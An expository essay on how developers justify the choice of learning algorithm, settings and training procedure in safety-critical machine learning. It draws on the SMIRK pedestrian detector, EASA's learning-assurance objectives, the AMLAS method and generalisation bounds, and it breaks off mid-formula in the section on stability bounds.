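# Verifying the choice of learning algorithm and its settings in safety-critical machine learning

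## What it means to justify a learning algorithm

A machine-learning system gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A developer collects examples, sets up a training procedure, runs it and installs the resulting model. How the developer chose the procedure matters little for a product that recommends songs, but an error in a system that brakes a car or reads a medical scan can kill someone. The people who have to approve such a system will want to know why the developer chose that kind of network and those settings, and why training stopped when it did.

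The *learning algorithm* is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. It includes the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the loss (the number that training reduces), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's weights), the remaining settings and the stopping rule. Each run produces one *fitted model*, which goes into the car. A *design parameter*, or hyperparameter, is a setting that the developer or an automatic search chooses, such as the number of layers, rather than a weight learned in training. Engineers often say "the algorithm" when they mean the fitted model. This causes trouble in safety work because good evidence about one can be weak evidence about the other.

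### A pedestrian detector and the choices behind it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually complete record of one such system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers rule out any use in a real vehicle. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the camera image to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A second network, an anomaly detector, then rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the image passes both networks and a few hand-written sanity rules, the car brakes at full power.

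The choices behind the pedestrian detector look like this:

| Choice | What the developers used | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Model family and architecture | YOLOv5s, a detector that handles each image in a single pass; 191 layers, about 7.5 million weights | Best balance of speed and accuracy in the supplier's published experiments, plus a feasibility check |
| Loss | Binary cross-entropy | Framework default |
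| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Framework default |
| Starting weights | No pre-trained weights | None |
| Batch size | 8 images per weight update | None |
| Stopping rule | 10 epochs (passes over the training data) | None |
| Confidence threshold | 0.448 | Keeps false alarms on the validation data below the required rate |

The developers set the threshold after training, but it is still part of the recipe because anyone repeating the procedure would have to set it again.

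Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, report no clear consensus on how to tune design parameters. Developers commonly use the framework's defaults, follow the literature or their own experience, work by trial and error, or run an automatic search.

### Three things "justified" can mean

If an assessor asks whether training for ten epochs was justified, a developer who answers "yes" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

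The developer might mean that the choice meets a stated target. Borg and colleagues set several for the pedestrian detector: it must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, raise false alarms at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres, and process at least ten images a second. On data set aside for independent checking, the trained network found 96.1% and missed 0.18%, but its false-alarm rate was 0.21%, about double the limit. With the anomaly detector switched on, false alarms fell to 0.015%, while the share of pedestrians found dropped to 94.4% and the share missed rose to 3.2%. The network therefore met these accuracy targets only when combined with the anomaly detector. A claim of this kind does not depend on whether twenty epochs would have done better.

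A developer who claims that a choice beats the alternatives needs a list of those alternatives and a measure for comparing them, and the measure can decide which one wins. By default, the YOLOv5 software ranks candidate models mostly by how tightly their boxes fit the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues replaced this with a simpler score that only requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by half, because an assessor can understand it more easily. For the anomaly detector, they ran their own comparison of three ways of cropping the input image and kept the most successful. They relied on the supplier's experiments for the architecture and report no comparison for the number of epochs.

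Or the developer might mean that the team implemented the choice as designed: the code computes the documented loss, runs ten epochs, and keeps test images out of training. SMIRK uses the YOLOv5 architecture unmodified, so for the detector this claim depends largely on code that someone else wrote. Ashmore and colleagues add that reproducing the training of a complex network is rarely easy, and that machine-learning teams often neglect the record-keeping it requires.

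Each of these claims can hold without the others. A network can pass all its tests even if a bug gave it a different learning rate from the documented one, and a faithful implementation of the best available option can still fail to meet the safety requirements. SMIRK's safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use) claims that the model satisfies its safety requirements on test data. It separately claims that the type of model and its parameters are appropriate. Borg and colleagues cite the model development log as support for these separate claims. The log lists the batch size and the number of epochs without a reason for either, so most of the support for these choices has to come from the test results.

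### Data splits, seeds and operating conditions

All of this evidence depends on which data the developer used for what. Training data determine the network's weights. Validation data guide the developer's decisions during development, such as when to stop training or where to put a threshold. (In software engineering, "validation" means an independent check that a system serves its users' needs, and people regularly confuse the two meanings.) Test data measure the result, but the measurement is reliable only if nobody has used those data to make a decision. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has turned the test set into a validation set, and the winning score will tend to overstate the model's performance.

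SMIRK's developers used about 80% of their development data for training and the rest for validation. Because the simulated camera produces ten nearly identical frames a second, they kept all frames of each video sequence on the same side of the split. They used another 139,526 images for their own tests, and engineers from another company who had not helped build the model used a further 208,884 for verification. No simulated person appears in more than one of the development, test and verification sets. For example, the child and the construction worker appear only in the verification images.

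Training also involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are usually random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random parts, so the same code, data and seed should in principle give the same fitted model. With a different seed, the same learning algorithm produces a different fitted model.

The *operational design domain* is the stated range of conditions a system is designed for. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h. The domain's boundary greatly affects the measured miss rate. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed 0.6% of the images of children within 80 metres and 24% of those further away, a distance Borg and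 colleagues count as outside the domain.

A list of conditions still doesn't define an error rate, because the rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. The pedestrian detector missed about 2% of all pedestrians in the verification images but 16% of those partly outside the camera's view. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 images show such a pedestrian, so they barely affect the average. On a road where pedestrians are often partly out of view, the same network would have a much higher error rate.

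### Model risk and algorithm risk

Statisticians handle this by fixing a probability distribution $P$ over the cases that the system will meet. Let $\ell(f(X), Y)$ be the loss when model $f$ sees input $X$ and the true answer is $Y$; in the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The *model risk* is the expected loss on a new case:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right], \quad (X, Y) \sim P.$$

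This is a property of one fitted model. The *algorithm risk* is an average over all the models that the learning algorithm might have produced. If $A$ is the learning algorithm and $\hat{f}_n$ the model that it returns from $n$ training examples and a seed, then

$$R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat{f}_n)\right],$$

where the average runs over random training sets of size $n$ and over random seeds. The definitions follow Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, who treat the seed as an extra input to the algorithm alongside the data.

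In an invented example, a developer trains the same pedestrian detector five times, each time with a new random seed and a freshly collected training set of the same size. The developer then tests each model on enough data that measurement error is negligible. The five models miss 2.1%, 2.6%, 3.0%, 3.4% and 6.9% of pedestrians, so four meet the 4% limit and one exceeds it.

Each of these figures is approximately a model risk. Four models pass and one fails badly. The average, 3.6%, is a rough estimate of the algorithm risk. The five runs vary so much that the standard error of the average is about 0.9 percentage points, so the developer cannot be confident that the true algorithm risk is below 4%. On this evidence, the developer could reasonably install the first model, but could not reasonably claim that the training procedure gives a miss rate of 2.1%.

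An average also doesn't show how much the runs vary. A developer who plans to retrain every month will probably care at least as much about how often a run exceeds 4%, which happened here in one run in five.

The variation between runs also depends on what the developers changed. They often repeat training with new seeds but keep the same training set, because data cost more than computing time. Five such runs show how much the seed matters, but they leave out the variation from collecting different training examples, which the definition of algorithm risk includes. Borg and colleagues report one trained detector, so their results are evidence about a single draw of training set and seed, however many images they used.

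Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, examined five statistical tests for deciding whether one learning algorithm outperforms another on a given task, and found that two widely used ones too often detect a difference where none exists. His advice depends on how many times the developer can run the training. If ten runs are possible, he recommends a test based on repeated cross-validation (training on part of the data, testing on the rest, then swapping), in part because it directly measures the variation due to the choice of training set, which a single run cannot show.

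Luo and Barber distinguish evaluating a fitted model from evaluating the algorithm that produced it, and comparing two fitted models from comparing their algorithms. They illustrate the usual mistake with the sentence "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", which sounds like a claim about an algorithm but rests on one fitted model's score on held-out data. Evaluating a model is easy with enough held-out data, but evaluating an algorithm is far harder. Luo and Barber prove that no test that only runs the algorithm and observes the results can do this reliably without many times more data than one training run uses.

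Which risk a safety argument should address depends on what the developer will do next. If one model goes into the vehicle and never changes, the relevant risk is that model's own, because pedestrians will never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced. Algorithm risk matters when the developer will retrain after collecting new data, fit a separate model for each hospital or camera, or offer the recipe to others, because the resulting models do not exist yet and cannot be tested. SMIRK's developers, for example, propose widening its operating conditions as future work. That would mean training a new model, and the old test results would not apply to it.

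One could reasonably object that the choice of learning algorithm needs no justification once the model is frozen, because a large enough test can show whether the model performs well enough. I expect most statisticians would agree if the measure is average error under the tested conditions.

 that is largely right. It is less convincing for conditions that the test hardly covers, such as the partly visible pedestrians above, where knowledge of how the training procedure usually behaves may be most of what an assessor has.

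### Why every justification is relative to a task

No learning algorithm is best at everything, and the no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example. On each of three mornings, a person guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule, however sensible, makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half. By the same reasoning, choosing the model that does best in cross-validation has no advantage over choosing the one that does worst.

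The weak point is the assumption that all histories are equally likely. If they were, the past would carry no information about the future and learning would fail, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to accept the assumption. A more modest result holds without it. For any fixed rule that maps data to a model, there is some task on which it does badly and another rule does well. In one textbook version, if the training set covers at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which the algorithm's expected error is above one quarter while another algorithm makes no errors. Any collection of camera images meets this condition, because it covers far less than half of the possible images.

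This leaves plenty of room for justification, provided that the developer states the assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate models, and that the developer's choice of class expresses assumptions about the task. Theory can then show that a method does well relative to that class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the point that no class of models has an absolute justification, one that would hold for every task. For SMIRK, the supplier's experiments support YOLOv5s on the supplier's images. Applying those results to a simulated country road requires the further assumption that the two tasks are alike in the respects that affect the network's performance. The evidence for that assumption is the developers' own feasibility check and tests.

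## Documented reasons and the standards that ask for them

SMIRK's development log records a batch size of 8 but no reason for it. A sentence of explanation would have taken the developers very little effort and given an assessor something to check. Regulators and standards bodies increasingly expect developers of safety-critical systems to document such reasons, and the expectations in aviation are particularly detailed.

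EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, set these out in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance with no legal force, but companies seeking approval for a system can use it to see what evidence EASA is likely to want. EASA can also refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in service.

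Aviation needed new guidance because its older standards assume that an assessor can trace each line of code to a written requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that nobody can do this with the weights of a neural network. The usual measures of test coverage fail too, because a single test case can exercise every neuron. EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements.

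### EASA's sixteen learning-management objectives

Issue 02 has sixteen objectives for learning management. EASA lists them in the order of the work, but they can also be sorted by whether the evidence describes the learning algorithm or the fitted model:

| Objective | What the applicant does | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-01, LM-02 | Describes the architecture; sets requirements for the model family, learning algorithm, loss, starting weights and design parameters, and acceptable levels of bias, variance, robustness and stability | Learning algorithm |
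| LM-03 | States how far the safety argument relies on the training hardware and software, and qualifies them accordingly | Learning algorithm |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Provides a numerical generalisation bound, then checks it on test data | Depends on the bound |
| LM-05, LM-06 | Records the training results; assesses any later change to the model, such as removing weights to save memory | Fitted model |
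| LM-07, LM-08 | Accounts for bias and variance in choosing the model family; shows that training is reproducible; checks the selected model against the limits | Mostly learning algorithm |
| LM-09, LM-10 | Tests the model on test data and against its requirements | Fitted model |
| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the learning algorithm | Learning algorithm |
| LM-12, LM-13 | Verifies that the model copes with noisy inputs and adverse conditions | Fitted model |
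| LM-15, LM-16 | Describes the final model; confirms that its verification is complete | Fitted model |

A batch size would come under EASA's objective LM-02. EASA expects the planning documents to describe how the applicant selected and checked the training requirements, including the design parameters. The applicant also has to explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures. SMIRK's developers give "framework default" as their reason for using binary cross-entropy. That reason would not meet the objective because it doesn't connect the loss function to the rate of missed pedestrians.

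EASA sets no numerical limits here. Applicants set their own limit for each measure, depending on the use, and have to document it. Two applicants could therefore satisfy LM-02 with very different limits, and an assessor would have to judge whether each limit is strict enough.

### Bias, variance and reproducibility

In statistics, bias is the systematic error that remains when a model family is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the fitted model changes with the training set. A larger network usually has less bias but may have more variance. Under LM-07, EASA wants a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance is high. The applicant can estimate both by resampling, for instance by training repeatedly on different parts of the data. The usual choice is the model with the lowest validation error. EASA also permits a simpler model that meets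 the performance requirements, because simpler models are easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

EASA connects reproducibility with low variance, which is a stronger demand than getting the same network twice from the same code, data and seed. A team could reproduce one network exactly and still get a much worse one from a new training set. Exact repetition falls under a separate configuration management objective, which covers version control of the data sets and the tools used to transform them.

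The suggested check for LM-08 is less convincing. EASA proposes to measure bias as the mean of the training error and variance as the statistical variance of that error. A network that memorises its training set makes no training errors, so it would score zero on both measures however badly it performed on new images. Large networks can often come close to memorising their training sets. The resampling methods under LM-07 provide better evidence because they test each model on data not used to train it.

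### Two kinds of stability

LM-11 and LM-12 both concern stability. For LM-11, the applicant analyses how the outcome of training responds to changes during development, such as replaced examples, labelling errors, different starting weights or a different search over design parameters. For LM-12, the applicant checks how the finished model's output responds to fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain.

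In the invented example of five training runs, one model did far worse than the rest, which is a problem under LM-11. The developer could discard that model, install one of the others and easily pass LM-12, but the next retraining might go wrong again. Repeated runs are the obvious evidence for LM-11, although testing alone can rarely establish that an algorithm is stable without far more data than a single run uses.

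### The bound that applicants cannot yet calculate

For LM-04, the applicant provides a generalisation bound. In EASA's notation, $E_{in}$ is the error on the training data, $E_{out}$ is the expected error in operation, and the gap between them is $G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$. The applicant chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$, and shows that

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta,$$

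where the probability runs over the training sets of a given size that the developer might have drawn. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the claim would be that for more than 99.9% of such training sets, the error in operation is within one percentage point of the training error. This is a statement about the learning algorithm, and if applicants could prove it with useful numbers, it would be strong support for their choice.

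EASA accepts that, for large models such as neural networks, the known generalization bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. This is largely because the classical bounds have to hold for every model that the network could have become. For now, EASA suggests using a bound from the testing phase, which does not depend on the model's complexity but needs a large test set in addition to the training data.

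Such a bound applies to one fixed model, and its probability reflects the random draw of test cases. An applicant who meets LM-04 with such a bound has good evidence about the fitted model but none about whether the learning algorithm was a sensible choice. LM-14 also becomes much less useful, because checking a bound against the test data that produced it adds no evidence. The applicant would need a second test set for a real check.

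Gaps like this are part of the reason EASA limits what it will approve. Aviation grades each item of hardware or software by how serious its failure could be, with level A the most serious. At first, EASA will accept machine-learning components only if they contain no level A or B items, partly because nobody has worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept nothing more critical than level D, partly because LM-04 is difficult to meet.

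### Draft rules and standards

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA is developing binding rules separately from its guidance. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rules, takes Issue 02 as its basis. EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, still describes it as a proposal. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the consultation was to last three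 months, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. The first draft leaves out reinforcement learning, which the guidance now covers.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are also writing an industry standard, called ED-324 in European documents and ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) in American ones. They hope that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will both accept it, as the two regulators did with the existing standard for airborne software. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the standard was still a draft. Its first release was planned for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. The working group had not agreed on guidance for A or B.

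Other sectors make similar demands. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, also relies on a structured assurance argument. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system to include the key design choices, their rationale and the assumptions behind them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Act instead works by amending the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA's draft rules are meant to put the Act's requirements into effect.

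EASA wants the requirements for training in the planning documents, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to have the documentation ready before the system goes on the market. That could be long after training, so the provider can meet the deadline with reasons it worked out after training.

### From a development log to a safety claim

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for turning a log of decisions into an argument for safety. The stages run from defining the component's role to installing it in the full system. At each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the safety case. The template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until a specific piece of evidence can support each of them.

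The fourth stage covers model learning. Each time the team decides on a model structure, a learning strategy or a setting, it records the decision and the reason in the model development log. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for road signs in a self-driving car. Filled in with the log entries that they describe, the argument looks roughly like this:

- Main claim: the development of the road-sign detector is sufficient.
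  - The selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data. *Evidence: test results for missed signs and false detections.*
  - The development approach is sufficient.
    - The type of model is appropriate. *Evidence: a log entry that YOLO has worked in other driving systems, with its known problems.*
    - The model's parameters are appropriate. *Evidence: a log entry that training started from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles meet similar scenes.*
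    - The development process is appropriate. *Evidence: log entries on image mixing and a changing learning rate, with reasons and the improvement that the team observed.*

SMIRK's safety case divides its claims in the same way.

The structure lets an assessor challenge specific points. The argument from the truck, for example, depends on the scenes being similar. A truck's camera may sit higher and see signs from a different angle, so the assessor could ask for a comparison between training from the truck's weights and training from scratch. Paterson and colleagues require more evidence when a team combines several training techniques in a new way. The team must then show that the combination does not reduce the expected benefit of any technique.

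In these claims, "appropriate" means only that YOLO is suitable for meeting the stated requirements, not that it is the best choice. A team could therefore make this argument without having tried any other detector.

In the example, the team trains many candidate models and uses the internal test data to compare them. Several meet the limits for both missed signs and false detections, and the team picks the one with the best trade-off between the two. This weakens the first branch, because the chosen model's score on the internal test data is likely to be somewhat too high. AMLAS deals with this at the fifth stage, where the team tests the model on verification data that played no part in its development.

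Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a template argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. A completed diagram looks much the same whether the log entry behind a claim records a careful experiment or contains a single sentence about common practice.

### Bought-in models

A company that buys a trained model often cannot know why the supplier chose its settings. EASA therefore exempts the buyer from LM-02, the objective that covers the choice of model family, learning algorithm and settings, but the buyer must still describe the architecture under LM-01. For LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, the buyer can rely on the supplier's documentation and has to meet an objective directly only if that documentation is insufficient.

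A buyer probably cannot make up for poor documentation under some of these objectives. Analysing the stability of a learning algorithm generally requires running it many times with the supplier's training data and code. If the supplier keeps both confidential, the buyer may have no way to meet LM-11.

The buyer's evidence is therefore mostly about the product. Before using the model, the buyer assesses whether its intended behaviour, performance and operating conditions fit the new application, prepares a suitable test set, and plans how to switch off any functions it does not need. If the model has to be converted for the target hardware, the buyer tests both the trained model and the converted one. If the supplier delivers a version already verified on a target platform, EASA waives the tests of the trained model, but the buyer must still test the delivered version for accuracy, stability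 and robustness.

These allowances end when a team continues training someone else's model on its own data. The team then has to meet LM-01 to LM-15 in full. Under EASA's guidance, this would include the road-sign team that borrowed weights from a truck. All fifteen objectives apply again if a developer updates an approved model with a newer version of the training software. If the company only wants to use an approved model at another airport, EASA expects no change under LM-01 to LM-03, but LM-04 to LM-15 apply.

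Proposed Issue 03 may make it easier to use off-the-shelf models. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the proposal allows such models, including large language models, within strict limits on how critical the application can be.

### Reasons written after the fact

Documented reasons are useful mainly because someone else can examine them. An assessor can trace a setting back to the decision behind it, ask to see the experiment cited in the log, and notice where a reason is missing.

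The main weakness of documented reasons is that a team can write them after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tries fifty configurations, keeps the one with the lowest validation error, and then records that its depth "suits the complexity of the scenes". That may be true, but it played no part in the choice. When applicants check whether their data are representative, EASA advises them to set the criteria for choosing a method first, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias". The same advice makes sense for choosing a learning algorithm.

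Planning documents help if the team dates them and keeps the old versions, but they aren't enough, because EASA also expects development to be iterative. If a model falls short on the validation data, the team may change its settings or switch to a different type of model, and repeat this until the performance is good enough. By then the plan may describe only the final configuration. An assessor who wants to know how the team chose it also needs the rejected candidates and their scores.

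A reason is more useful if the team records it before training, because it can then turn out to be wrong. If the team predicts in its log that a lower learning rate will make results more consistent between seeds, a first check would be to train with five different seeds at each rate. No result could count against "we followed common practice", because it contains no prediction.

A developer can keep a good log and still not know how much documentation is enough. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) include algorithm choice and model design in the evidence needed for certification. They deliberately do not address how much evidence would be enough for a component of a given criticality.

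### Should assessors look at the process or the product?

Some critics think this kind of documentation distracts from the main task. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that trust in an AI system should rest primarily on correct statistical tests. The developer would define the application precisely enough to draw random cases from it, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and test the system on an independent random sample. On this view, good reasons for an architecture add little to the test results and cannot make up for a failure.

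Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the draft ED-324 too focused on the development process and not enough on the deployed system. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. In practice, the FAA has looked at evidence about both the process and the system. When Collins Aerospace sought approval for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, it submitted test results and the training procedure, including the choice of tools and parameters.

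Defenders of process evidence can reply that a test result is reliable only if the test data was handled properly. The test that Nessler and colleagues propose requires an independent sample, and an assessor cannot tell from the score alone whether the sample was independent. If near-identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, the score will look excellent. An assessor can discover this only from records of how the team collected and divided the images. This is a strong argument for keeping careful records of the data, but a much weaker one for requiring a written reason for the batch size.

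They can also point out that a random sample contains few rare cases, such as SMIRK's partly visible pedestrians, so a careful process might prevent errors that a test on that sample would miss. But without test cases for those conditions, nobody would know whether it had. For rare conditions, collecting more of the relevant images for testing usually provides better evidence than explaining the settings further.

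EASA claims more broadly that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. This seems too strong for a frozen model, but much more plausible once the developer plans to retrain. A team that inherits a log recording only "ten epochs" doesn't know whether to keep that number when the training set doubles. If the log also records that training stopped at ten because the validation error had levelled off, the team knows to check when the error levels off on the larger set.

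## Guarantees from learning theory

A developer could in principle support a choice of learning algorithm with a proof instead of a written reason. Statistical learning theory offers generalisation bounds for this purpose, but, as EASA accepts, most of them are too loose for neural networks. The simplest bound, which takes a few lines to derive, shows where the looseness comes from.

### Counting the possible models

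Suppose a developer fixes one model and then tests it on $n$ independent cases. Let $R$ be its true error rate and $\hat{R}$ its error rate in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test result is too good by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(R - \hat{R} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives $n = \ln(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For a gap of one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and $\delta = 0.05$, the developer needs about 15,000 held-out cases, regardless of the size of the model.

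Training error needs different treatment, because training picks the model for its low error on those same examples. Among enough candidates, some will fit the data by luck. The way round this is to cover every candidate at once. If training can only return a model from a finite set $H$, the probability that at least one member has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ satisfies

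$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22 million. For the same gap and $\delta$, the developer would need about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ labelled examples. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million weights, so it would need more than seven times as many.

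The same formula is practical when $H$ is small. A developer who trains 1,000 configurations and picks the best on one held-out set needs about 50,000 held-out cases to keep the gap below 0.01. For a million configurations, the number rises only to about 84,000. A held-out set can therefore remain useful after a long search if it is large enough and the developer counts the configurations honestly. If early scores guide later attempts, the count has to include every configuration that the developer might have tried, not just those trained.

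Hoeffding's inequality also gives an unnecessarily high error bound for very accurate models. If a fixed model makes no errors on 15,000 cases, an exact binomial calculation shows that its true error rate is below about 0.02%, again with 95% confidence.

### VC dimension

Counting models is crude, because two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight will almost always behave alike. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures the variety of behaviour. It is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. In a VC bound, this number replaces $\ln|H|$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the developer needs many more examples than the VC dimension.

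This helps little with neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, studied networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The tightest known upper limits on their VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. A bound on the error rate calculated from such numbers is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but uninformative, because it is above 100%.

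Better mathematics cannot tighten a bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, because the bound has to hold for both correct and random labels. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on correct labels and got a test error of 1.8%. They then trained the same architecture on random labels for longer, until it misclassified only 0.7% of the training images. Its test error was 50.8%, no better than guessing. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of about 50 percentage points between training and test error, even when the labels are correct.

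### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can tell the two cases apart because they take account of the weights that training found. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before seeing the training data, the developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over models, called the prior. Any choice is valid, but a poor one loosens the bound.
2. After training, the developer describes the result as another distribution $Q$, called the posterior. This is usually the trained weights plus random noise, and the classifier draws fresh weights for every prediction.
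3. The developer calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models $h$ drawn from $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.
4. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q) \le \hat{R}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

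where $R(Q)$ and $\hat{R}(Q)$ are averages over the models in $Q$.

If the prior is uniform over a finite set $H$ and the posterior picks out a single member, the divergence is exactly $\ln|H|$, and the bound is nearly the same as the simplest one. The improvement comes from priors that favour some models over others. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the random initial weights. With Gaussian noise, the divergence then stays small if training moved the weights only a short distance and the network still works with noise added to them.

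They first trained the networks in the usual way to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then trained them again, adjusting the weights and the noise to make the bound as small as possible. For one network, the divergence was 5,144 and the randomised version misclassified 2.8% of the training images. The formula above gives a bound of about 24%, and a sharper form of the same theorem gives 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the randomised networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

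The bounds were several times too high, but they were among the first informative ones for networks with far more weights than training examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) obtained bounds much closer to the test error in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* by using better training objectives and a prior learnt from part of the data. They computed the bounds from the rest of the data, which had not influenced the prior.

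| Data and network | Prior | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (ten classes), 4 layers | Random starting weights | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits (ten classes), 4 layers | Learnt from 50% of the training data | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), 15 layers | Learnt from 70% of the training data | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The learnt priors account for most of this improvement. On the digits, the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, and the final training hardly changed it. The developer has in effect trained a network on half the data and checked it on the other half. The bound is therefore good evidence about the fitted model, but the settings used to learn the prior don't appear in it.

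Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues work this way because they want a method that trains on all the data and still produces a guarantee, with no separate test set. This could be valuable where labelled examples are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

### Stability bounds

Stability bounds are the closest that theory comes to justifying a training setting directly. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing one example from any training set changes the resulting model's loss on any case by at most $\beta$. For losses between 0 and $M$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

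$$R \le \hat{R} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is useful only if $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. With $\beta = 1/n$, $M = 1$ and 15,000 training examples, it allows a gap of about five percentage points, compared with about one percentage point for a held-out test of the same size. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that support vector machines and some other classical methods that penalise complex models are stable enough. For these methods, $\beta$ is proportional to $1/(\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves $\beta$, but it may also raise the training error.

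Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train Faster, Generalize Better*, did the same for stochastic gradient descent, SMIRK's optimiser. If the loss is a smooth, convex function of the weights (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the learning rates are small enough, then

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

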